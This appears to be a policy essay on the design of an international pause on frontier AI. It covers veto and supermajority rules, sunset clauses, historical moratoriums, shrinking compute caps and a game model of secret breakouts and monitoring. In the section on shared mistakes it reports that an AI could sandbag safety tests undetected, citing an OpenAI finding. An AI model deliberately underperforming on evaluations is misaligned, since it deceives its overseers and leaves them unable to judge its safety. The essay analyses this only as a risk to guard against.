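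| Votes needed | If lifting is safe | If lifting is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | almost 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.59 | 0.0003 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.0000001 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.00008 |

Requiring all ten parties to agree almost eliminates mistaken decisions to lift a pause, but it also blocks nearly two-thirds of justified ones. Requiring eight of the ten to agree blocks only 7 percent of justified decisions, and the chance of a mistaken one is still less than one in 10,000. The eight-vote rule also blocks fewer justified decisions and allows fewer mistaken ones than unanimity among two or five parties.

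The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to lift the pause by mistake than to continue it by mistake. An official who starts out thinking that safety and danger are equally likely, and who considers a mistaken lifting 99 times as bad as a mistaken continuation, should prefer a threshold of eight out of ten to any other. Unanimity would be the best rule only if a mistaken lifting were about 95,000 times as bad. Some people would accept that ratio, because they would be comparing human extinction with a delay until the next vote.

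Better evidence would make unanimity less likely to block a justified lifting. If each party had a 0.99 probability of recognising that lifting the pause was safe, instead of 0.9, ten parties would approve a justified lifting 90 percent of the time. But a single party that had decided never to agree would reduce that figure to zero. Under the eight-of-ten rule, a justified lifting would still pass 77 percent of the time despite such a party, even if the others' probability remained 0.9.

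The parties would probably vote more than once. If development stayed unsafe for ten years and two parties voted independently each year, the chance that they would wrongly lift the pause at some point would be 34 percent. If eight of ten parties had to agree, the chance would be less than 0.1 percent. Governments seldom change their minds at random from year to year, so 34 percent is too high for two real governments. Even so, two vetoes offer much less protection than one might think, particularly in a pause that lasts for decades.

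### When everyone makes the same mistake

These figures are too optimistic because they assume the parties make mistakes independently. Governments judging the same AI would read many of the same test results. If the AI could deliberately do badly on tests without anyone noticing, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra could, it might fool all of them at once.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a shared failure that makes every party vote to lift the pause, whether or not it is safe. Unanimity among ten parties would then let through 1.00 percent of mistaken liftings, and the eight-of-ten rule 1.01 percent. Both rates are far higher than the tiny probabilities in the table, and requiring ten votes instead of eight adds almost no protection. Unanimity would still block about 64 percent of justified liftings.

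Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in fields from archaeology to cryptography. Even a low rate of shared failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, however many observations agree. In their most extreme case, analyses of a test for prime numbers underestimated its error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

Shared evidence makes deadlock less likely. If all ten parties relied entirely on a single report, they would vote as one, so a justified proposal to lift the pause would pass with probability 0.9. But a mistaken proposal would pass with probability 0.2, and the ten vetoes would protect people no better than one.

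Pressure can have the same effect as bad evidence, since a powerful country might threaten its allies, or AI companies might win over several governments. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a defendant went free if the judges voted unanimously to convict. He argues that this rule made sense if the court might have been captured. Captured judges all vote the same way, so a single dissent is a sign that the judges were free to disagree.

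His reasoning gives a strange result in the ten-party example. With even starting odds and the same 1 percent chance of shared failure, the probability that lifting is unsafe is still 2.7 percent after a vote of ten to nil, because a shared failure could easily have produced that vote. After a vote of nine to one, the probability is about one in 95,000. An official who would accept at most a 1 percent risk should therefore lift the pause after the divided vote but not after the unanimous one.

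A treaty should not include that rule, because it assumes that a shared failure always sways every party, and in practice one sceptic might well resist. Dewan notes that the result does not hold for ordinary herding, in which people copy early voters who had some real evidence. Another of the Sanhedrin's rules is more useful. The most junior judges voted first, before they could defer to their seniors. Parties to a pause could vote by sealed ballot or have the smaller countries vote first, and each could run its own tests. These measures would do more to prevent the parties from lifting the pause by mistake than giving an eleventh party a veto.

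### Strategic voting

Unanimity can also fail because voters know it is the rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries, and the argument carries over to a pause. Suppose each of ten governments runs its own tests, which look good with probability 0.9 if lifting the pause is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. One government gets a bad result and has to decide how to vote.

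1. Its vote makes a difference only if the other nine all vote to lift. Otherwise the pause continues anyway.
2. If the others are voting honestly, that means all nine got good results.
3. Nine good results and one bad one make safety about 95,000 times as likely as danger, if the odds were even to begin with.
4. The government should therefore vote to lift, against its own evidence.

Every other government with a bad result can reason the same way. If they all always voted to lift, a unanimous vote would provide no information and the reasoning would fail, so they vote to lift only some of the time. In this example, if they all refuse to accept a risk above 1 percent, a government with a bad result votes to lift about 30 percent of the time. A justified lifting then passes with probability 0.49 and a mistaken one with probability 0.0003. The risk of a mistaken lifting is nearly 3,000 times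 as high as under honest unanimity, and almost four times as high as under the eight-of-ten rule, where no government gains by voting against its evidence.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. Similarly, the chance of mistakenly lifting the pause rises from about 0.0003 with ten governments to about 0.0004 with twenty.

The governments in this example are doing what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Anyone able to block a group's decision, they suggest, should imagine being its most pessimistic member and ask what the others' confidence implies. By their own standards, the ten governments do a little better this way than by voting honestly, because they block fewer justified decisions to lift the pause. But they give up most of the protection that made unanimity attractive.

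People do seem to reason like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people voted on a problem similar to a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' overall decisions did not match the theory.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replied that jurors in real trials can fail to reach a verdict and can talk to each other before they vote, and that the 1998 model leaves out both features. When he added either one, he found conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule.

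The first half of this reply is little help in the case of a pause. According to Povilonis (2026), 49 American states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases, so a divided jury does neither, and the prosecutor can retry the case. But when parties to a pause disagree, the pause continues, just as the defendant in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model goes free unless the jury votes unanimously to convict.

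Discussion before the vote is more promising. If the ten governments honestly shared their test results and all had the same 1 percent limit, they would all vote to lift the pause whenever at least eight results were good. Requiring unanimity would then give the same success rates as the eight-of-ten rule.

Governments would be less candid with each other if they had different limits on acceptable risk. A government willing to accept a 5 percent risk would want to lift the pause after only seven good results, so it would have a reason to hide a bad one from partners who insisted on eight. Feddersen said that unanimity did not appear to promote discussion as well as some people had thought (Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*). Bad results would be harder to hide if inspectors could see each country's raw test results. Strategic voting would then probably be a smaller problem for a pause than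 shared mistakes or the sale of vetoes.

### Sanctions on Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 for invading Kuwait. A Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. The sanctions had no end date, so any one permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing a decision to lift them.

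After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition for lifting sanctions on Iraq, but its resolutions were ambiguous about what Iraq had to do. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995) describes a "reverse veto", in which the sanctions could not change until all five permanent members thought Iraq had met the objectives "as defined by each of them". The five had different priorities, so each had its own exit condition, and Iraq would have had to satisfy the strictest. A vague condition such as "broad scientific consensus" would cause the same problem in an AI treaty.

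The Council was still deeply divided a decade later. Its members had argued over the "trigger" for lifting the sanctions, but the "smart sanctions" proposal that the United States and Britain made in June 2001 hardly mentioned weapons inspections. It would have allowed some foreign investment and tried to stop smuggling. MERIP's *Smart Sanctions* (2001) concluded that the two governments now seemed inclined to make the system more or less permanent.

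The sanctions ended after an American-led invasion overthrew the Iraqi government. In May 2003 fourteen members of the Council voted to lift them, with Syria absent. The resolution allowed this before UN inspectors had certified that Iraq no longer had banned weapons (PBS, 2003). The Council had kept the sanctions for more than twelve years while it waited for that proof, then lifted them without it because the countries that had been blocking the change now wanted it. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the Council did not end its remaining weapons-related measures until December 2010, according to Uppsala University's *Iraq*.

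Judged by the declared aim of disarmament, much of this looks like mistaken continuation. A defender of the veto could fairly reply that nobody outside Iraq could be sure of that at the time, and that the veto insured against a danger that turned out to be small. But the veto was easy for the United States and Britain to maintain, because the sanctions did great damage to Iraq's economy and cost the two countries relatively little. A government that vetoed the end of an AI pause would also be restraining its own companies, so it would have more reason to agree when the evidence improved. A veto would therefore probably cause less trouble in an AI pause than it did in Iraq, except where it belonged to a country with no AI industry to restrain.

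The Council's practice was already changing before the Iraq sanctions ended. In an open debate in April 2000, one speaker suggested that resolutions could specify criteria for lifting or suspending sanctions (United Nations, 2000). Uppsala University's *Terminated sanctions* records that the Council imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000 and let it end in 2001. Measures the Council adopted in March 2001 had a one-year limit. The lawyer Lutz Oette, in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (2002), called this change the end of unlimited sanctions. The International Peace Institute's *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* raises the idea of a default twelve-month limit, so that anyone proposing indefinite sanctions would have to justify them clearly.

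When sanctions have a time limit, a permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to end them instead of prolonging them. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali and offered its own draft, which would have kept the sanctions but dismissed the panel of experts who monitored them. That draft did not get enough votes, so the sanctions ended, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) recounts. An AI pause could end the same way, through a dispute over inspectors, even if every government said it wanted the pause to continue.

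### Rules short of unanimity

A supermajority rule such as eight of ten does very well in the worked example and gives a single holdout little bargaining power. But the United States or China could be outvoted, and neither would be likely to accept a treaty that let eight other countries decide when its main rival could resume building superintelligence. The International Whaling Commission requires a three-quarters majority to change its moratorium, but the interests it has to reconcile are less powerful.

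As a compromise, the parties could require consent from the United States, China and six of eight other countries. In the example, a justified lifting would then pass with probability 0.78 and a mistaken one with probability 0.00005. Requiring only the two powers' consent would make a justified lifting slightly more likely to pass, but a mistaken one about 800 times more likely. The treaty could also treat abstentions as the Security Council does. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) explains that a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision. A government with doubts could then decline to endorse the lifting without preventing it.

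Another option is to give fewer countries a vote. Scher and colleagues say their draft is more flexible because few parties have to agree to change it. With two voters, bargaining is easier and neither can blame a third country for a failure. But everyone else would have to live with the result, and Bostrom and colleagues point out two objections to this kind of vote. First, there is a moral case for including people whom the decision will affect. Second, a vote limited to those capable of acting leaves out anyone who judged the technology too dangerous to develop, so the remaining voters may be too favourable to it. Countries with large AI industries might be biased in this way. Adding a few countries without such industries would correct some of the bias, though some of them might be tempted to sell their votes.

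A treaty could also require a government to justify its veto. This alone would not achieve much, because governments already defend vetoes by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements and said that the resolution would impede peace talks. A stricter rule would require the government to name the test result it objects to and the result that would change its mind. The government could still invent a technical objection, but if the developers then produced the result it had asked for, it would find a second refusal embarrassing. Some objections would rest on secret intelligence, so the treaty might need a small panel to examine that evidence in private.

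Governments could instead use their vetoes when they write the exit condition, and let a third party decide when it has been met. Galbraith calls such clauses "trigger terminations". In 1995 the Security Council decided that certain sanctions connected with the war in Yugoslavia would end, without another vote, a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed a peace agreement. For the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Council even reversed the effect of the veto, so that a permanent member could use it to bring sanctions back but not to stop their return (Security Council Report, 2025).

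Galbraith thinks such clauses also make it easier to reach an agreement, because governments hesitate to approve something they may be unable to undo. But the Yugoslav trigger was a signature, which anyone could verify, whereas a finding that AI is safe would be open to dispute. Governments would probably let others decide on small increases to the compute limit long before they let others decide whether to permit superintelligence.

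Vetoes could also expire. Any party could block a lifting of the pause for twelve months, say, after which eight votes out of ten would be enough to approve it. A government that had noticed a real danger would have a year to run more tests and persuade two others to vote against it. If it failed, the other parties would have lost only a year. A holdout also could not demand much in exchange for giving up so short a delay. The drafters would need to prevent the parties from taking turns, since ten governments that each used a twelve-month veto could delay the same decision for ten years. Allowing the whole group one delay at each step would give the parties enough time to consider a warning.

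## Time limits and what happens when the parties cannot agree

A veto only blocks a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when the parties cannot agree. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a government that refuses to agree keeps the pause going, but under Finke's five-year agreement, the same refusal would apparently end it.

### The same votes under two defaults

Suppose three countries have joined a pause and meet after five years to decide its future. Their treaty might say that the pause lasts until all three agree to end it, or that it lapses unless all three agree to renew it. The last column shows what would happen if a simple majority decided.

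| Countries that want the pause to go on | All must agree to end it | All must agree to renew it | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| 2 | Continues | Lapses | Continues |
| 1 | Continues | Lapses | Ends |
| 0 | Ends | Lapses | Ends |

If the treaty requires unanimity, the default determines the outcome whenever the countries disagree. Under majority voting, the default makes no difference if nobody abstains and there is no tie. In a group of ten that needs eight votes to do anything, the default determines the outcome when between three and seven members want the pause to continue.

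If every country must agree to renew a pause, any one of them can end it. In the earlier worked example, two parties who must both agree to lift the pause do so wrongly 4 percent of the time. If they must both agree to renew it, the pause wrongly lapses 36 percent of the time.

Short terms add to the danger because the pause must be renewed more often. If the two parties voted independently each time, a pause on an unsafe technology would survive five renewals only about 11 percent of the time. Real governments change their minds less often than this assumes, but they can also disagree about the length and terms of a renewal they all want.

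### What time limits are for

For centuries, national legislatures have used sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless someone renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default. The House, the Senate and usually the president must agree to repeal a permanent American law, so any one of them can keep it in force. Renewing a temporary law requires the same agreement, so any one of them can end it by refusing. Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first Congress, argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal of a tax on imports. Congress included the end date, and it would have to decide whether to include one in a pause on AI if it ever passed one.

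An end date also forces people to reconsider. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make legislators debate the army again and vote on it publicly. Gersen adds three reasons. Legislators know more by the time a law comes up for renewal, which helps most when their first decision was probably wrong. A frightened public may demand too much after a disaster, and a temporary law gives the fear time to fade. Lobbyists are also more likely to tell the truth if they will need the same legislators again in a few years. All three reasons apply to a pause on AI, which a government might well impose in a hurry after an accident, relying on companies for much of its information.

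Gersen admits that legislators may ignore what they have learned. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and argues that sunset clauses generally do not give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

When Gersen wrote, nobody had counted how often Congress renews temporary laws, but his examples include both lapses and renewals. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years. Many provisions of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 11, were due to end in 2005. After a short extension and an intense debate, Congress renewed most of them in March 2006. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm, so a government that adopts a sunset clause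 can't safely predict whether the law will be renewed.

A temporary law can also be a poor experiment. If compliance is expensive and companies expect the law to lapse, they may put off adapting to it, and legislators then learn little about how a permanent law would work. Gersen thinks temporary laws do better when they allow time for outside knowledge, such as scientific research, to develop. Much of the case for pausing AI is that it would allow time for such research. But companies that expected a pause to lapse would have less reason to pay for safety research.

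### How an end date changes the bargaining

Whoever can let a law expire gains influence over anyone who depends on it. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* found that reviews before expiry give American state legislatures a bargaining tool, because they make the threat of a veto over state agencies credible. A legislature could use a pause's expiry date in the same way, for example by refusing to renew the pause until the AI regulator published its test results.

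Renewals also take up time. In 1992 expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs in Congress, according to figures Gersen cites. A pause with a two-year term would compete for attention with other expiring laws. Lobbyists would also know in advance when to press their case, which Finke counts among the drawbacks of a fixed limit.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, and on whether key lawmakers could accept it, rather than on the temporary law's merits. A government that disliked an AI pause might still vote to renew it if the alternative were an unregulated race, while more governments would accept its end if a strict licensing system would take over. People who want a pause to last might therefore be tempted to leave the fallback as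 frightening as possible, but this would be reckless because renewals sometimes fail by accident.

### Treaties with and without an end date

Gersen compares his argument with a 2001 model of treaties by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. Governments often sign a treaty without knowing how its benefits will be divided. If they make it permanent, they may be stuck with a bad bargain, but if they renegotiate constantly, the burden of the talks outweighs the benefits. A treaty with a fixed term lets them try the bargain, see how it works and then negotiate again. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more useful a fixed term is, provided that they learn something during the trial period.

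The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, was her main example. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which a conference of the parties would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This meant a single holdout could neither end the treaty nor block its extension. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain new promises on disarmament, including a target date for a treaty banning nuclear tests, but once they had agreed to the indefinite extension, they could no longer threaten to withhold it.

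START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, had a 15-year term, which the two sides could agree to extend by five years at a time. They let it expire in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, took effect 14 months later, and during the gap neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's arsenal. New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of no more than five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026.

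The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention both have unlimited duration. An AI pause of unlimited duration would need a kind of exit condition that Finke did not find in any of the treaties he surveyed.

The NPT's method would suit an AI pause well because the parties would have to reconsider the pause on a known date, but a quarrel between two of them would not automatically end it. The obvious obstacle is that the United States and China would have to accept a majority vote. They might accept this if the vote could only extend the pause for a few years at a time and could not lift it without their consent.

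### The WTO's ban on digital duties

In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as software or films downloaded from abroad. The moratorium lasted until the next ministerial conference, usually about two years away, and renewing it required a consensus of all the members. They renewed it 11 times in 27 years (Ambey, 2026, *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*).

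The moratorium lapsed twice in its early years, although nobody had tried to end it. Conferences in Seattle and Cancún broke down over other matters before members renewed it (Jose, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, 2026). The gaps lasted from December 1999 to November 2001 and from September 2003 to July 2004 (South Centre, *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce*, 2024). No member introduced duties in either gap, and ministers extended the moratorium retrospectively after the first one.

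Renewal became harder as digital trade grew, because several developing countries came to believe that the moratorium reduced their revenue and their freedom to make policy. Each renewal also needed every member's consent, so members could ask for something in return. Elms (2026), in *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*, writes that some came to see the moratorium as a useful "hostage" in other negotiations. In 2022 a group that included India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal and gave way only in the last days of the conference. The members then agreed that the moratorium would expire on March 31, 2024, unless they extended it.

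One option before WTO members at their 2024 conference was to require an explicit agreement to terminate the moratorium. South Centre points out that this would have reversed the usual rule, because the moratorium would have continued unless every member agreed to end it. Instead, the WTO (2024) set the moratorium to end at the next conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first, and added that it "will expire on that date".

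The next conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. By then, members mainly disagreed about how long the extension should be. The United States had wanted a permanent moratorium but would accept one until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two years. India had also changed its position and backed an extension to 2030 if members linked it to a separate dispute over intellectual property complaints, according to Business Standard's *India must revisit stance on ecom moratorium at WTO after MC14*.

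Other demands complicated the renewal. Some developing countries insisted that a longer ban on digital duties should come with an equally long ban on those complaints, and the adoption of a plan to reform the WTO also depended on a deal, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. Business Standard reports that disagreements over agriculture also contributed to the failure of the talks. The conference's chair said "We ran out of time," according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026), and the moratorium expired.

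So the moratorium ended even though the countries at the centre of the dispute all wanted to extend it. Under the opposite default, it would have stayed in force despite the same dispute. The table of three countries makes renewal look easier than it is, because it assumes that parties who all want a pause to continue will manage to renew it. They also have to agree on how long it should last and what each of them gets in return. An AI treaty could remove at least the first of these problems by fixing the length of each renewal in advance.

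The members have not restored the moratorium since it lapsed. In May, Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension. But *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reported that the WTO's General Council, which can act between conferences, ended a meeting on October 6 without a decision on the moratorium. *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (Trade β Blog, 2026) found no real progress in any WTO negotiations since the summer, and noted that governments were preoccupied with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs.

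Smaller groups have tried to replace the moratorium. At the conference, 67 members announced interim arrangements for a broader agreement on electronic commerce, which includes a permanent ban on digital duties among its parties. Elms says the agreement will take effect once at least 45 of them have completed the domestic steps. Another group, with 23 members as of May, promised to charge each other no such duties from May 8. These pacts define electronic transmissions more broadly than some WTO members would accept, so the countries that most wanted the moratorium have ended up with a stronger version among themselves.

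By July there was little sign that anyone was rushing to impose duties, and Elms explains that customs offices have no practical way to collect them. The lapse of an AI pause might not be so harmless, because companies would be ready to use their chips to train models that same day. Governments could not extend the pause retroactively to a model that someone had already trained. A pact among willing countries would also work less well for AI. 23 countries can keep trade with each other duty-free whatever the rest do, but agreeing not to build a dangerous AI would not protect them from one built elsewhere. The WTO case is good evidence of how easily a renewal can fail, but much weaker evidence of how bad the results would be for AI.

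### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland and the EU

Switzerland's moratorium on growing genetically modified crops also has an expiry date, yet it has lasted for more than twenty years. Voters approved it for five years in a referendum in November 2005, and parliament has renewed it repeatedly. In 2012 a national research programme concluded that the crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment, but parliament still extended the moratorium.

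The Swiss and WTO moratoriums had the same default, but Swiss renewals need only a majority in each chamber of parliament, so a few dissatisfied members can't block renewal to win concessions. Swiss farmers also had little to lose, because they were growing none of the banned crops when the moratorium began. A government whose AI companies were losing money every month would probably find renewal harder, even by majority vote.

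The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in about 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products. They had enough votes to prevent the majority needed for approval, and for years the European Commission did not push approvals through. The EU never wrote the halt into law, so it had no expiry date or exit clause.

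The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the WTO in 2003. In 2006 a panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay in handling applications, but did not decide whether the crops were safe. By then the halt was over. The EU had adopted its labelling rules, and in 2004 the member states' ministers could not agree either to approve or to reject an application to sell a type of modified sweetcorn. Under EU law the decision then went back to the Commission, which approved the sweetcorn that May.

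The EU halt began because governments could block approvals, and it ended because the law gave the decision to another body when they deadlocked. An AI treaty could similarly send a disputed renewal to a third party, which would be less drastic than letting the pause lapse or continue indefinitely. The EU case also shows the legal risk of an informal pause. If an AI regulator stopped answering applications, companies could challenge the delay in court, and the regulator could not justify it by citing an agreed condition for resuming approvals.

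### A fixed cap that loosens by itself

A pause can also weaken without any change to its text. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after five years a training run at a fixed compute cap will achieve what would have taken 243 (3⁵) times as much computation at the start.

The table applies this assumption to the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. The last column shows how low the cap would have to go to keep capability at its starting level.

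| Years after the cap takes effect | FLOP originally needed to match a run at the cap | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a developer could lawfully match it after about 15 months. After a little over four years, even runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval, would be as effective as those the treaty banned on its first day.

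The factor of three is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. Developers test many new methods in large training runs, which the cap would forbid, so progress might slow. At a factor of 1.5 a year, the effective increase over five years would be about 8-fold instead of 243-fold. But AI systems are doing more of the research, and if that raised the factor to 5, the increase would be more than 3,000-fold.

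Lowering the cap every year works for a while, but a low enough cap becomes impossible to police. Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size could perform 4.1 × 10²¹ operations in about a week, so by the fifth year someone could break the lowered limit without owning enough chips to require monitoring. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, including many used for harmless work.

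For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, and their ban extends to work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips and probably less reliable. Even partial success would help, though. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of two, the cap would loosen 32-fold over five years instead of 243-fold.

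Finke suggests that governments might eventually restrict what an AI can do, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves without help or carry out serious cyberattacks. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit. But nobody has yet defined these capabilities in a way that a determined developer couldn't get around, so he considers a compute cap more practical for now.

A pause that continues by default is therefore less secure than it looks if its main restriction is a fixed cap. A government that wanted to loosen the pause would not need to raise the cap. It could veto every proposal to lower it and wait for algorithms to improve. To prevent this, the treaty could schedule a yearly cut that took effect unless all the parties agreed to skip it. But if the schedule assumed faster progress than researchers actually made, the pause would grow stricter over time, and any one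 party could keep it that way. It would be safer to base each cut on that year's measured improvement in algorithms, using a method the parties agreed on before the pause began.

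## Why a party might break or leave a pause before it is lifted

A government can resume development without winning a vote or waiting for better algorithms to weaken the limits. It can restart in secret or announce that it is leaving the agreement. It may do either because it expects another government to do so first.

### Two countries and a secret advance

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause as a game between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other in AI. Each can pause or advance. In the main example, the four possible outcomes have these values for either country:

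| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to a country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split control equally unless one advances and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that makes it.

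The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by advancing its AI whatever the other does, so without monitoring they race.

A distant exit condition makes cheating more tempting. A government complies partly because it hopes to resume development safely later. If it believes scientists will never reach the consensus required to lift the pause, it has less to lose by breaking the agreement. Its rivals can work this out too, and may start preparing for it to leave.

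A known end date can also weaken the incentive to comply. On the last day of a pause, nobody can punish a cheat by cancelling the rest of it. Governments that expect cheating on the last day have less reason to comply the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. They are rarely certain that the date will hold, so the pause need not break down completely. But companies can prepare for the end date without breaking any rule, by buying chips, securing electricity and planning their next training runs. Finke suggests that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

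As the end date approaches, a follower also has less to gain from secretly breaking the pause to catch up with the leader. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, a follower that began a secret programme after about month 32 would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan assumes that a pause freezes AI capability while computing power keeps doubling every six months, perhaps because companies need it to serve customers. Quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so a country that cheated could advance twice as fast with each year that the pause lasts.

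In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap *G* each month, and copying closes a share *δ* of whatever remains. Catching up then takes ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might buy only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so the two estimates of how long a country could safely pause alone differ by a factor of two.

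If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. This shortens the leader's response window, the time it has to notice a breakout and restart. Gan first assumes that restarting takes no time, so the window equals the catch-up time.

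A fixed standard for how quickly inspectors must detect a secret programme can go out of date. If they can detect one within ten months, they are fast enough on the first day of the pause. But a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors found anything.

### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it may cost

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for a whole window of *w* months is then *e*⁻ᵐʷ. If it stays hidden, the cheating country gets 3.2. If not, the other country restarts and both get 1.0, the value of a race. The expected value of cheating is no more than the 2.5 from complying if the chance of staying hidden is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms gives *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the required detection rate.

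Each country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from avoiding a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost at 27 for a rate of one finding per month, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long. The window falls below that length at month 18.9.

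| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24 in the model, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would reduce the payoff from pausing so much that both countries would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Racing is also an equilibrium, because neither country wants to be the only one that pauses.

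Deterring a breakout is also a weaker aim than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings per month. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

A distant exit condition could lower the value of mutual restraint because the parties would expect a very long wait. By the same arithmetic, if that value fell from 2.5 to 2.3 and nothing else changed, cooperation would be possible for only about four months, and if it fell to 2.0, cooperation could not begin.

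### How far to trust the dates

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
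| Countries equally capable, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, but cannot copy it | Never possible |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third, and Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game. This raises the value of mutual restraint to 2.6, so a shorter response window is enough.

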